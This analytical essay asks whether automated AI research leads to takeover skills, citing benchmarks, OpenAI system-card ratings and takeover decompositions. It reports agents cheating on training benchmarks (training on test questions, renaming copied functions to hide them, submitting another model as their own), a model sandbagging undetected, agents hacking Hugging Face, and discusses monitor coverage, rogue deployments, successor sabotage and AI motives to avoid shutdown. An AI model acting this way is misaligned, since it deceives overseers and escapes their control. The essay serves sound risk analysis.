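*When Domains Interact* (2026) tested whether skills transfer between fields by training Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four fields. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose by about 20 points whichever field it had trained on. Its skill at science also improved after training in other fields, though less readily. Its skill at logic problems and puzzles hardly changed unless it had trained on logic problems or puzzles.

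The training method makes a large difference to how well skills transfer to new tasks. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained to use software tools averaged 44% on science and mathematics questions after reinforcement learning, but 3% after a standard form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own improved answers. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, then tested them on a simulated shopping website. Agents that reasoned step by step during training succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for those that went straight to an action. The reasoning did not improve performance on the household tasks themselves, where agents without it sometimes did slightly better.

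Other experiments found much less transfer between skills. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that two small models trained on identical mathematics data both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics disturbed a model's other skills less than training it to imitate examples did, but produced only limited gains outside mathematics.

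These results fit Reed's argument better than they first appear to. A base model has already been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics, and a little reinforcement learning in any field may teach it to use that material. Transfer of that sort brings out a skill that was already in the training text rather than creating a new one. But all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may transfer skills more widely.

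The leading models' best results are in mathematics. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Such results suggest that AI isn't limited to the level of the people whose examples it learned from. However, they are little evidence of whether this ability transfers to other fields, because a computer can check every step in mathematics, so companies can give models almost unlimited practice.

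Biology is a better test because laboratory experiments can check the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports that its general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates, and a company called Onava made and tested 322 of them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of these, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%, although the two figures come from different experiments. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for one target and only one was for another,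 according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

The models did better when they began with a protein that already worked. In a second experiment, they rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that attach to the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) attached. In a computer test of building a protein around a fixed fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

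A general model that comes close to a specialized tool in a field far from coding is evidence for transfer. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how much protein data GPT-6 had trained on, because biologists have put huge numbers of protein sequences and structures online. OpenAI also relied on specialized models for part of the work, and oaoage adds that memorization may have influenced some of the benchmark scores. Attaching to a target is only an early step toward a useful protein, which must also be stable, attach to nothing else and have the right effect in the body.

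The clearest evidence that skill at AI research doesn't automatically transfer to other skills comes from tasks that almost anyone can do. Kelly and colleagues wrote the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text or symbols.

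The questions make AI failures look more common than they generally are, because Kelly's group kept only question types that at least one of five models had already got wrong. But the result shows that large improvements in reasoning have not fixed every other weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which asked models 2,876 questions about pictures, also found consistent weaknesses on things that people see at a glance. Even small error rates can matter in a long plan. An AI that succeeds at each step 98% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, completes a 20-step plan only 67% of the time.

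Poor vision is a fairly mild problem for the master-capability claim, though, because automated researchers could make their own data to train a model to see better. For example, a program can draw millions of pictures of mugs and record how many of them it drew with steam. The failures show that a skill may not arrive unless someone works on it, but a company with many automated researchers could assign plenty of them to it.

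### Can AI agents train a model in a skill they choose?

Several groups have now tested whether AI agents can do this work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small raw model, one powerful chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. The tests covered two levels of mathematics, science, coding, function calling (turning a request into a correct command for another program), creative writing and health advice. Agents received no starting code or data. The four raw models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

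As a human baseline, the group used the versions of the same models that their developers had trained further and released. These averaged 51.1%, and the raw models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, closing a little over a third of the gap. Some of that gain was superficial, because raw models often get the answer right but write it in the wrong form. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%.

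The comparison with human developers is unfair to both sides. Expert teams had thousands of hours of chip time for each model, while the agent had ten. But the teams were building general-purpose models, and the agent had to improve only one score. Agents sometimes beat the teams on that score. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

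Later agents have closed much more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for Qwen3-4B, one of the four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. That is about four fifths of the gap, although a comparison with the earlier third is rough because it covers only one model. The result varied greatly by skill:

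| Skill | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Writing code | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |

The agent beat the developer at function calling, which has exact right answers. Creative writing doesn't, so an AI judge compares each piece with one by a smaller model, and the agent reached little more than a quarter of the developer's score. An AI judge also scores health advice, but the agent nearly matched the developer there, perhaps because that judge works from a written list of what a good answer should contain. If so, automated researchers could train a model in a fuzzy skill once somebody has written down what success looks like. The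 agent did poorly at competition mathematics, even though the answers are easy to check. Ten hours on one chip may not be enough for a skill that hard.

Real developers have to improve many skills at once without damaging others. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose training data for mathematics, coding, finance, medicine and science together. Each agent worked for five rounds on each of three small models. After every round, the agent saw scores on one set of tests, but the researchers judged the result on tests it never saw. This design guards against Goodhart's law, at least within each field.

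The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, improved the hidden scores by 2.3 points on average. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol improved them by 0.6 points, and one using a DeepSeek model lowered them by 0.3. The largest gain was in medicine, where one model's score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. Mathematics scores often fell, and the best agent lowered one model's score from 65.3% to 61.0%. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the agent kept working after its best round.

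Those gains are small. Wang's group fixed a fairly basic training method and let the agents choose only the data and a few settings, so the agents could not use reinforcement learning or invent a technique. The experiment still suggests that broad improvement is considerably harder for agents than raising one score. An AI that wanted several takeover skills could avoid part of the problem by training a separate model for each.

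Agents also raised scores without raising skill, a small-scale example of Goodhart's law. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for cheating, and it flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Some agents trained their models on the test questions, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model as its own. The judge could catch this cheating because the correct procedure was clear and the test data was known. Cheating would be harder to catch in a field without a trustworthy test, and automated researchers that cheated this way might believe, or lead people to believe, that they had produced a skill when they had not.

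The experiments support the master-capability claim for skills with a clear score, but much less for skills that are hard to score. An agent can already take a small model that is very poor at function calling and make it better than the developer's version in less than a working day. But none of the tests covers persuasion, strategy or deception, and all of them use models far smaller than any that could pose a threat.

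### Sorting takeover skills by feedback

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will speed up research most where there are clean metrics and rewards that a computer can verify. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software, the best models' scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to above 85% by early 2026. Lermen's main concern is that safety research will fall behind because it is harder to measure. The same reasoning suggests that automation would speed up research on hacking more than research on political strategy, because hacking has much better metrics.

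Dangerous skills can also come from related harmless ones. Lermen notes that Claude Mythos Preview is reportedly strong at both attacking and defending computers. Lermen also cites an experiment in which open-source models trained on a leading model's chemistry answers became better at dangerous chemistry, although the leading model had safeguards. Reed's argument is weaker here, because a skill with no practice data may be closely related to one with plenty.

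Feedback puts a floor under a skill's conversion lag. If a skill takes n rounds of trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, and each result takes a time f to arrive, then

conversion lag ≥ n × f

More researchers can run more trials in each round, but they cannot start the next round until they have the results of the last. With invented waiting times, 50 rounds would take this long:

| Kind of skill | Examples | How success shows | Wait per round | 50 rounds |
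|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Hacking, copying itself to new servers | A computer checks | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Social | Persuasion, political strategy, long-range planning | People act differently | 2 weeks | About 2 years |
| Physical | Biology, manufacturing | A laboratory or factory reports | 3 months | 12.5 years |

AI research itself belongs mostly with software, since a small experiment can finish within hours, though a full-size training run takes far longer.

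Feedback on social skills is noisy as well as slow. If one message changes the minds of 10% of its readers and an improved version changes 11%, a researcher would have to show each version to about 15,000 people to detect the difference reliably. An AI company with a large user base could do that in a day, if it were willing to experiment on its customers. An AI working in secret would find it much harder. Both would find it easier to measure whether readers say they agree than whether they later vote, pay or keep a secret, and an AI trained on the easier measure could learn only how to get people to say they agree.

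For strategy, the problem is too few trials instead of too many people. A company can study thousands of sales conversations, but there are only a few coups, wars or national elections a year, and each is different. Long-range planning is in between. An AI can practice months-long software projects in simulation, where a computer can check the outcome, and some of that ability would probably carry over to plans that involve people.

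The table can also mislead because reasoning, simulation and transfer reduce the number of real rounds. In the protein experiment, computers screened the designs, and Onava tested hundreds in a single batch. If a skill needed 5 real rounds instead of 50, the social skills in the table would take 10 weeks and the physical ones 15 months. Much of the disagreement between Reed and his critics is about the number of real rounds. Reed thinks a data center can do little of the work in advance for most skills, so the number stays large. Someone who expects broad transfer thinks an AI would start with most of the skill and need only a few corrections.

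Nobody has measured n for persuasion or strategy. Results on function calling and protein design suggest that n can be small for skills with exact tests or a lot of public data. Results on creative writing, the closest of the seven PostTrainBench tests to persuasion, suggest that n stays larger where the score depends on taste.

The length of these lags changes when the invented takeover scenario becomes feasible. With lags of 6 months for persuasion and planning, and no need for physical production, it became feasible in month 24. With lags of 12 months, it becomes feasible in month 30. If Reed is right that the lags are 24 months, persuasion and planning would develop without automated researchers in months 30 and 36, before automated researchers could have produced them. The scenario then becomes feasible in month 36, the same month as without any automation of AI research.

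## Do other dangerous skills arrive before AI research is automated?

If AI becomes dangerous at hacking or biology before it can do AI research, people who watch only AI research will notice too late, and breaking takeover down into separate skills is useful from the start. If AI research comes first, the list of other skills matters only to the extent that AI research ability takes longer to produce some of them than others. Forecasters disagree about which will come first, partly because they disagree about what AI companies are trying to build and how many skills a researcher needs. They can now check their expectations against the ratings OpenAI gave its own models in 2026.

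### Companies are aiming at AI research

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate one job, its own research. Faster research improves everything a company does afterward. Until that effect weakens, the company has little reason to work on unrelated skills, except to earn money or attract investors and staff. Paleka thinks this explains why programmers noticed much more AI progress than people in most other jobs did in 2025, when coding agents were basically the only competent AI agents.

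On this view, AI will improve steadily at AI research and abruptly at most other things. Companies have worked so hard to make AI good at AI research that a delay there probably reflects a real difficulty, since they would already have made any easy gains. A delay in a neglected skill may only mean that nobody has tried. Paleka expects a year or two in which publicly available models do much worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research. Once companies have automated AI research, they would quickly automate the other tasks too, so teachers and novelists would see a more sudden change than AI researchers.

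A neglected skill of this kind arrives late and has a short conversion lag, which is the combination that best fits the master-capability claim. Neglect also makes low test scores less reassuring. If a model is bad at persuasion because its developer never worked on it, the score measures how persuasive the model is now, but not how much work it would take to improve it. Reed would answer that many skills lag because the practice data does not exist, in which case extra effort would not produce a sudden jump.

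Paleka expects skills to arrive separately, based on the history of AI training. Until about 2019, developers trained each system for a particular task. From 2019 to 2023, they trained models on more and more of the internet, and the models improved at almost everything without anyone aiming for it. Since then, developers have gone back to choosing what a model should learn, using carefully sourced data and practice tasks. Paleka thinks reinforcement learning will eventually generalize better to skills that nobody trains directly. But the remaining skills are more specialized and less related to one another, so Paleka doubts that the broad gains of 2019 to 2023 will return.

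Paleka writes about jobs, but the same argument implies different timing for different skills in takeover scenarios. Hacking relies on reading code, writing code and finding faults in it, and a company trains for all three when it wants an AI researcher. So hacking should arrive at about the same time as AI research or earlier, whether the company wants it or not. Persuasion, political strategy and biology share much less with AI research and should come later, unless customers pay for them.

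### An AI researcher needs many other skills

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that by the time AI can do a researcher's entire job, it will also be able to do most other jobs, and that companies will probably have already automated a large share of ordinary work.

Epoch AI's evidence comes from the tasks researchers do. It took a list of 14 tasks for medical scientists from a large survey of American occupations and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, such as writing journal articles and grant applications. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The other four included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease. Epoch AI then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks in 12 common research occupations, and it classified many of the tasks as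 requiring a person to be physically present or to do complicated work on a computer.

This evidence covers research jobs in general, but AI research is unusual because almost all of it happens on computers. An AI could therefore automate AI research while being unable to do a plumber's job, or a medical scientist's, which can involve physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI's argument holds better for the abilities that all research shares, such as working with a team and finishing long, complex projects. An AI with those abilities would already be a fairly good long-range planner, so planning would probably arrive along with the ability to do AI research instead of after it. But a researcher doesn't need to win over a hostile public or organize a coup, so these abilities would not guarantee either skill.

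Epoch AI and Paleka also disagree about which kind of automation would earn AI companies more. American labor productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that growth. Businesses and governments spend about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. Epoch AI concludes that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research, and should concentrate on ordinary work.

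These figures are a weak guide to an AI company's incentives for AI research. Epoch AI notes that most of the benefit of research usually goes to people other than the company that paid for it. A company that speeds up its own AI research keeps much more of the benefit, because its next model is better than its competitors'. Epoch AI responds that limited chips for experiments would stop automated AI research from speeding up progress much, so its view of the order in which skills arrive depends partly on this compute bottleneck. If AI labor has already sped up research at Anthropic as much as METR thinks, Paleka's account of the incentives looks more accurate.

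### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

Some dangerous skills may arrive first because they are easier to train. Lermen's point about clear metrics applies to hacking, since a computer can check whether an attack on another computer worked.

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on the order in which these skills arrive. It rates its major models in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement, and it requires stronger safeguards at two levels, High and the more serious Critical. The ratings appear in system cards, which report on a new model's tests and risks. The ratings below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and from Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which quotes the card for the newest models.

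| Model | Date in 2026 | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | Critical | High | Below High |

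Hacking reached High earlier than the table shows. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose OpenAI model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). About eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model available outside the company to reach High in AI self-improvement. By then, OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity.

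OpenAI's models improved a lot at cyberattacks between July and September. GPT-5.6 could find security flaws and build pieces of attacks, but OpenAI found that it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended system by itself. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's experts gave it a widely used web browser to attack and watched without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

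Astra's hacking still had gaps that would matter in a takeover. It did not succeed against any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. On a set of shorter exercises, it averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% at evasion, which an AI trying to take over would need to stay hidden after it got in.

OpenAI's system card bases Astra's self-improvement rating on five tests. In one, Astra had to find the faults in 41 of OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 78%, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In the other tests, Astra had to speed up code for OpenAI's chips, improve a small training run, train an existing model further and enter machine-learning competitions.

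All five tests set the goal in advance, so none requires a model to decide which research is worth doing, the part of AI research that is hardest for models. OpenAI also cautions that success on the small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a full-size one. The High threshold for AI self-improvement is therefore some way short of automating AI research, and the Critical threshold is above High.

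Hacking ability has already had real effects. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. At the time, nobody had automated AI research, and OpenAI had not yet released a model rated High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI then put strict controls on its training and testing to close the weaknesses the agents had exposed.

### Why the order of the ratings is weak evidence

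OpenAI defines the levels separately for each category, and they have no common unit, so the table can't be read as a ranking with hacking first, biology second and AI research third. The High level in biology covers helping a novice create a known threat, while the Critical level in cybersecurity covers attacks that an AI can carry out without a person guiding it. A model can reach one threshold before another because it is better at that skill or because OpenAI set that threshold lower.

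If OpenAI had required 75% on its research-debugging test, Astra would have passed in September, two months before GPT-6.2. If OpenAI had required success against Irregular's fully hardened targets for the Critical level in cybersecurity, Astra might have missed that level. Different thresholds could therefore change the order in which the two skills appear to arrive, even with no change in the models' abilities.

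Whether biology skills arrived before AI research ability depends on which skills a takeover scenario requires. Astra scored about 56% on a set of virology questions on which human experts averaged 22%, and an AI advising human accomplices would need this kind of ability. But Astra fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on all four of the newer tests for the Critical level, which concern predicting and designing biological systems. An AI inventing a new pathogen would need something closer to those abilities. OpenAI gave Astra its High rating as a precaution and says that laboratory studies could change it, so AI may reach that level later than the rating suggests.

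The dates could also be too late because the ratings concern released models, which OpenAI uses internally before release. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, since better prompting, more training or longer attempts might bring out more ability. A model might also hide what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra could underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI told it to. Mowshowitz notes that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and that its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. The drop doesn't prove deliberate underperformance, but he worries about the problem in general. If a model held back more in some categories than in others, the order of the ratings could be wrong.

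The descriptions of what the models did are better evidence than the labels. By September, an AI could find unknown flaws in a major browser and exploit them without expert guidance, while people at AI companies still chose the research projects. This supports the view that dangerous hacking ability came before fully automated AI research. The Hugging Face incident also supports it, regardless of where OpenAI set its threshold.

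The comparison is a little unfair to AI research, however, because OpenAI's experts chose Astra's target and gave it a goal. AI agents also do very well in AI research when people give them a clear goal, as Claude did when it made training code run 52 times faster. On tasks where somebody else sets the aim, hacking may have been only slightly ahead. But hacking a system that somebody else picked is still useful to an AI with bad aims, because the attack itself provides access, money or computing power, while running an experiment that somebody else picked helps it much less.

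OpenAI also doesn't rate several takeover skills, namely persuasion, political strategy and long-range planning, so its record can't show whether they came before or after AI research. The three categories it does rate fit Paleka's account fairly well, since hacking is the closest of the three to an AI researcher's work. They also fit the simpler explanation that hacking is easy to score.

### Gradual progress and sudden danger

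A model may become dangerous suddenly even if each of its skills improves smoothly. The LessWrong post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues this for AI research ability, but it can happen with any skill that takes many steps.

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and an AI fails at each one 20% of the time. If it can't recover from a failure, it completes about 1% of its attacks. Halving the failure rate to 10% raises that to 12%, and two more halvings raise it to 36% and then 60%. The failure rate at each step falls by the same proportion each time, but someone who looks only at completed attacks would see the AI go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

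OpenAI's tests show a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 could already produce pieces of attacks in July. On an internal test of breaking through protective software, which gave no credit for partial success, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 22 challenges and Astra solved ten. On Irregular's longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Two models are too few to tell whether the underlying improvement was steady, since Astra may have been a much bigger advance than earlier releases.

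A second reason a takeover could be sudden is that it requires several skills at once. If AI became good at hacking and planning and no disaster followed, an observer could conclude that the danger was exaggerated, when only persuasion was missing.

There are two good replies. The first is that testers can measure the intermediate steps. One of OpenAI's hacking tests gives credit for each of the 16 stages of a complete attack, so a developer can see progress well before the first success and need not be surprised when a model crosses a danger line.

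The second reply is that danger grows gradually when attacks are easy to repeat. If an attack works 1% of the time and an attacker can easily try it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Hackers therefore don't need a reliable AI to do damage. For ordinary cybercrime, there will likely be a long period of many small incidents before AI becomes reliable.

A failed takeover attempt could lead people to shut the AI down or change its goals, so an AI that understood this would have a reason to wait until it was likely to succeed. This makes a long series of failed attempts before a takeover less likely. People might instead see many minor hacking incidents, which would show how good AI was at hacking but not whether it had the other skills needed for takeover or meant to use them.

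### How much warning the order gives

Judging by the record so far, dangerous skills can arrive with little warning. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity on July 9 and Astra Critical eight weeks later, on September 3. In early August, it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This gave outsiders about a month to prepare for Astra's release.

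In July, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers exploited them. It warned that this opportunity might narrow as offensive ability improved. Astra was much better at exploiting flaws, so OpenAI gave approved defenders more access to its abilities than it gave ordinary users. With that access, Astra completed all of the tested work on finding, analyzing and repairing flaws. But finding a repair takes hours, and installing it on every affected computer can take far longer.

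Because hacking ability arrived early, there is still more warning than if all the dangerous skills had arrived at once. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that is right, AI reached Critical hacking ability between about four and 15 months before it could make human researchers obsolete. Governments and companies can use those months to secure their computers, including the ones that hold AI models. They will learn much less about AI's skill at persuasion or political strategy, because hacking ability is a poor predictor of both.

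The other two accounts of the order imply very different warning signs. If Paleka is right, scores on tests of neglected skills could barely improve for a year or two and then rise sharply, so the best early sign would be progress in AI research. Developers could reduce the surprise by training a model in a neglected skill, under tight control, to see how quickly it improves.

Epoch AI expects the most visible lead-up to automated AI research. It predicts that several waves of automation, spread over several years or even decades, will displace workers on a large scale before AI transforms science or the economy. Public opinion would change, and governments would have a strong political reason to act before AI could do everything a researcher does. This warning would be reliable only if AI research requires the skills of most other jobs. If an AI can become an excellent AI researcher while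 remaining a poor office manager, the public may see little disruption before AI companies automate their own work.

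## What would an AI that can do AI research still need in order to take over?

Suppose the master-capability claim is right about skills, and automated researchers can build a model that hacks, persuades and plans as well as any takeover scenario requires. The AI that did the research still controls nothing. Several more things have to happen before its work leads to a takeover, and they make up a second, shorter decomposition:

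1. The AI works where a company trains its models.
2. The company uses the AI's research.
3. The successor built with that research has goals the first AI would accept.
4. People do not notice what is happening, or cannot stop it.
5. The successor's skills become power in the world.

An AI that uses its job to try to take over would follow this route. Research skill helps a great deal with some of these steps and hardly at all with others.

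### Getting in, being useful and staying hidden

An AI would first need access to an AI company's code, training data and chips, and companies have largely given agents this access already. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Research skill does not give an AI access by itself, but it is the reason companies grant it.

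Research skill helps most with the second step, because companies want to use good research. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work into doing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Agents already do most of the research and much of the reviewing. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. By the group's estimate, people see one in every one to two million records on the company's most-used internal platform. People still set the broad direction of research and approve expensive training runs and releases.

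Human approval may be a weaker check than it looks. Pistillo's group cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway. The AI researcher Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), compares the problem to a judge deciding on bail after software has labeled the defendant high-risk. He argues that if experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it very hard to challenge a superhuman AI that argues an even more capable one is safe. He therefore doubts that a person who approves each step is really in control.

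Staying hidden, the fourth step, takes different skills. An AI that knows how companies train and monitor models has an advantage, but it also has to deceive people and avoid mistakes for as long as its plan lasts. Even a quick human response leaves it some time. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Many alarms at once would be harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues note that 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear at 50 a week, although a company could surely work faster in an emergency.

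The best outside assessment suggests that in early 2026 agents had only part of what they needed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and the models are now much better at hacking.

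Research skill doesn't directly help with the fifth step. A successor it produces may be brilliant at strategy but still needs people who will listen to it, money to spend or machines to run. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's caution that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". A company can remove much of this obstacle by releasing the successor, since customers will then connect it to their email, bank accounts and laboratories.

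| Step | What research skill contributes | What else the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Working where models are trained | A reason for the company to let it in | The company's permission |
| Having its research used | Most of what is needed | Human approval of large decisions |
| A successor with acceptable goals | Possibly a great deal, possibly nothing | A way to give a stronger model chosen goals |
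| Escaping notice or control | Knowledge of how monitoring works | Deception, hacking and patience |
| Turning skills into power | Nothing directly | Access to people, money and machines |

### Why an AI might not want a successor

An AI that helps build its successor has many chances to interfere. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents could plant goals in the training data they generate, falsify safety experiments, or keep quiet about harmful behavior when a company uses them to grade another model. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a system called Agent-4 is supposed to make Agent-5 follow the company's rules but makes it loyal to Agent-4 instead. A test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives a model a similar choice between building a successor that follows the official specification and building one that shares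 the model's own values and only looks compliant to evaluators.

However, sabotaging work on a successor is much easier than controlling what the successor wants. A single bug can ruin a safety experiment, but giving a stronger model a particular set of goals is the alignment problem, which human researchers have not solved. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of AI inherits the bad goals of the generation that built it. The successor could well be bad for people, but it is much less clear that it would serve the goals of the AI that built it.

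In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear one. A very capable system can have any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A successor with different goals would therefore compete with its maker, and would probably win. The usual view is that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself, because a smarter agent is better at getting what it wants. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument and concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

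Salib thinks the AI can't solve this problem by copying its own goal into the successor, for two reasons. Suppose a company trains an AI by rewarding it for each paper clip it makes, and the AI trains a successor with the same rule. The successor then wants to make paper clips itself, so the two compete for steel.

Giving both systems the same score might not prevent the rivalry, because AI systems often learn a goal that differs from the score they were trained on. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys. The first paper clip AI might likewise have come to care about bending metal. A successor trained on the same score might discover that casting clips is faster and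 come to care about casting, which is worthless to the first AI.

To pass on its actual goals, the AI would have to find them among billions of adjustable numbers and reproduce them in a stronger system. People face the same obstacle when they try to read a model's goals. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, argues that modifying itself would not help the AI either, because keeping one's own goals the same over time is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them.

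Whether an AI would hold back from improving AI depends on which abilities it has. Salib considers three, which he thinks will most likely arrive in this order: recognizing the danger of a stronger successor, improving AI, and aligning that successor. An AI can recognize the danger if it knows that it has goals and that another system's may differ, whereas improving AI also takes advanced technical skill. Alignment comes last because few capable AIs have the right goals, so anyone searching for one will find many without them first.

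An AI that learned alignment before it could improve itself would be alarming, since it could start improving as soon as it was able and never need to stop. But Salib argues that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. If it is easier, people should be about to solve it, since they can already improve AI. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", giving people time to solve alignment first.

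Joshua Gans made a similar argument earlier, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his economic model, an AI that wants paper clips will not switch on a second AI that is better at accumulating power, because the first AI would then face the same control problem as the person who switched it on. Salib notes that the model assumes an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower, power-seeking systems, and that it can't align them. Salib's argument doesn't make the first assumption, and treats the second as a question of timing.

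If Salib is right, the strong version of the master-capability claim fails for any AI planning a takeover. Aligning a stronger model becomes another skill in the formula for when a scenario becomes feasible, with its own conversion lag. That lag could be long, because nobody has a good test of whether a model has the intended goals. An AI that makes training code run 52 times faster may be no closer to building a successor it can trust.

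The predicted plateau looks doubtful so far. In 2024, models could explain the danger of misaligned AI, and progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up with their help since then. That is only weak evidence against Salib, whose argument concerns AIs with lasting goals of their own. Today's models may not have such goals, or may be unable to act on them. He also accepts that people could build AI systems with no real grasp of their own goals and use them to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger.

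### Ways around the problem

An AI with lasting goals might solve alignment before people do, because it could test thousands of versions of a successor and its goals might be simpler than human ones and so easier to pass on. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* suggests that an AI might design a kind of AI that is much easier to understand, whose goals it could set directly. The alignment would also have to last over many generations. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows in a theoretical model that an agent that is imperfect at choosing its best action can lose alignment exponentially as it modifies itself. As a rough illustration, if each generation kept 95% of its predecessor's goals, about 36% would remain after 20 generations.

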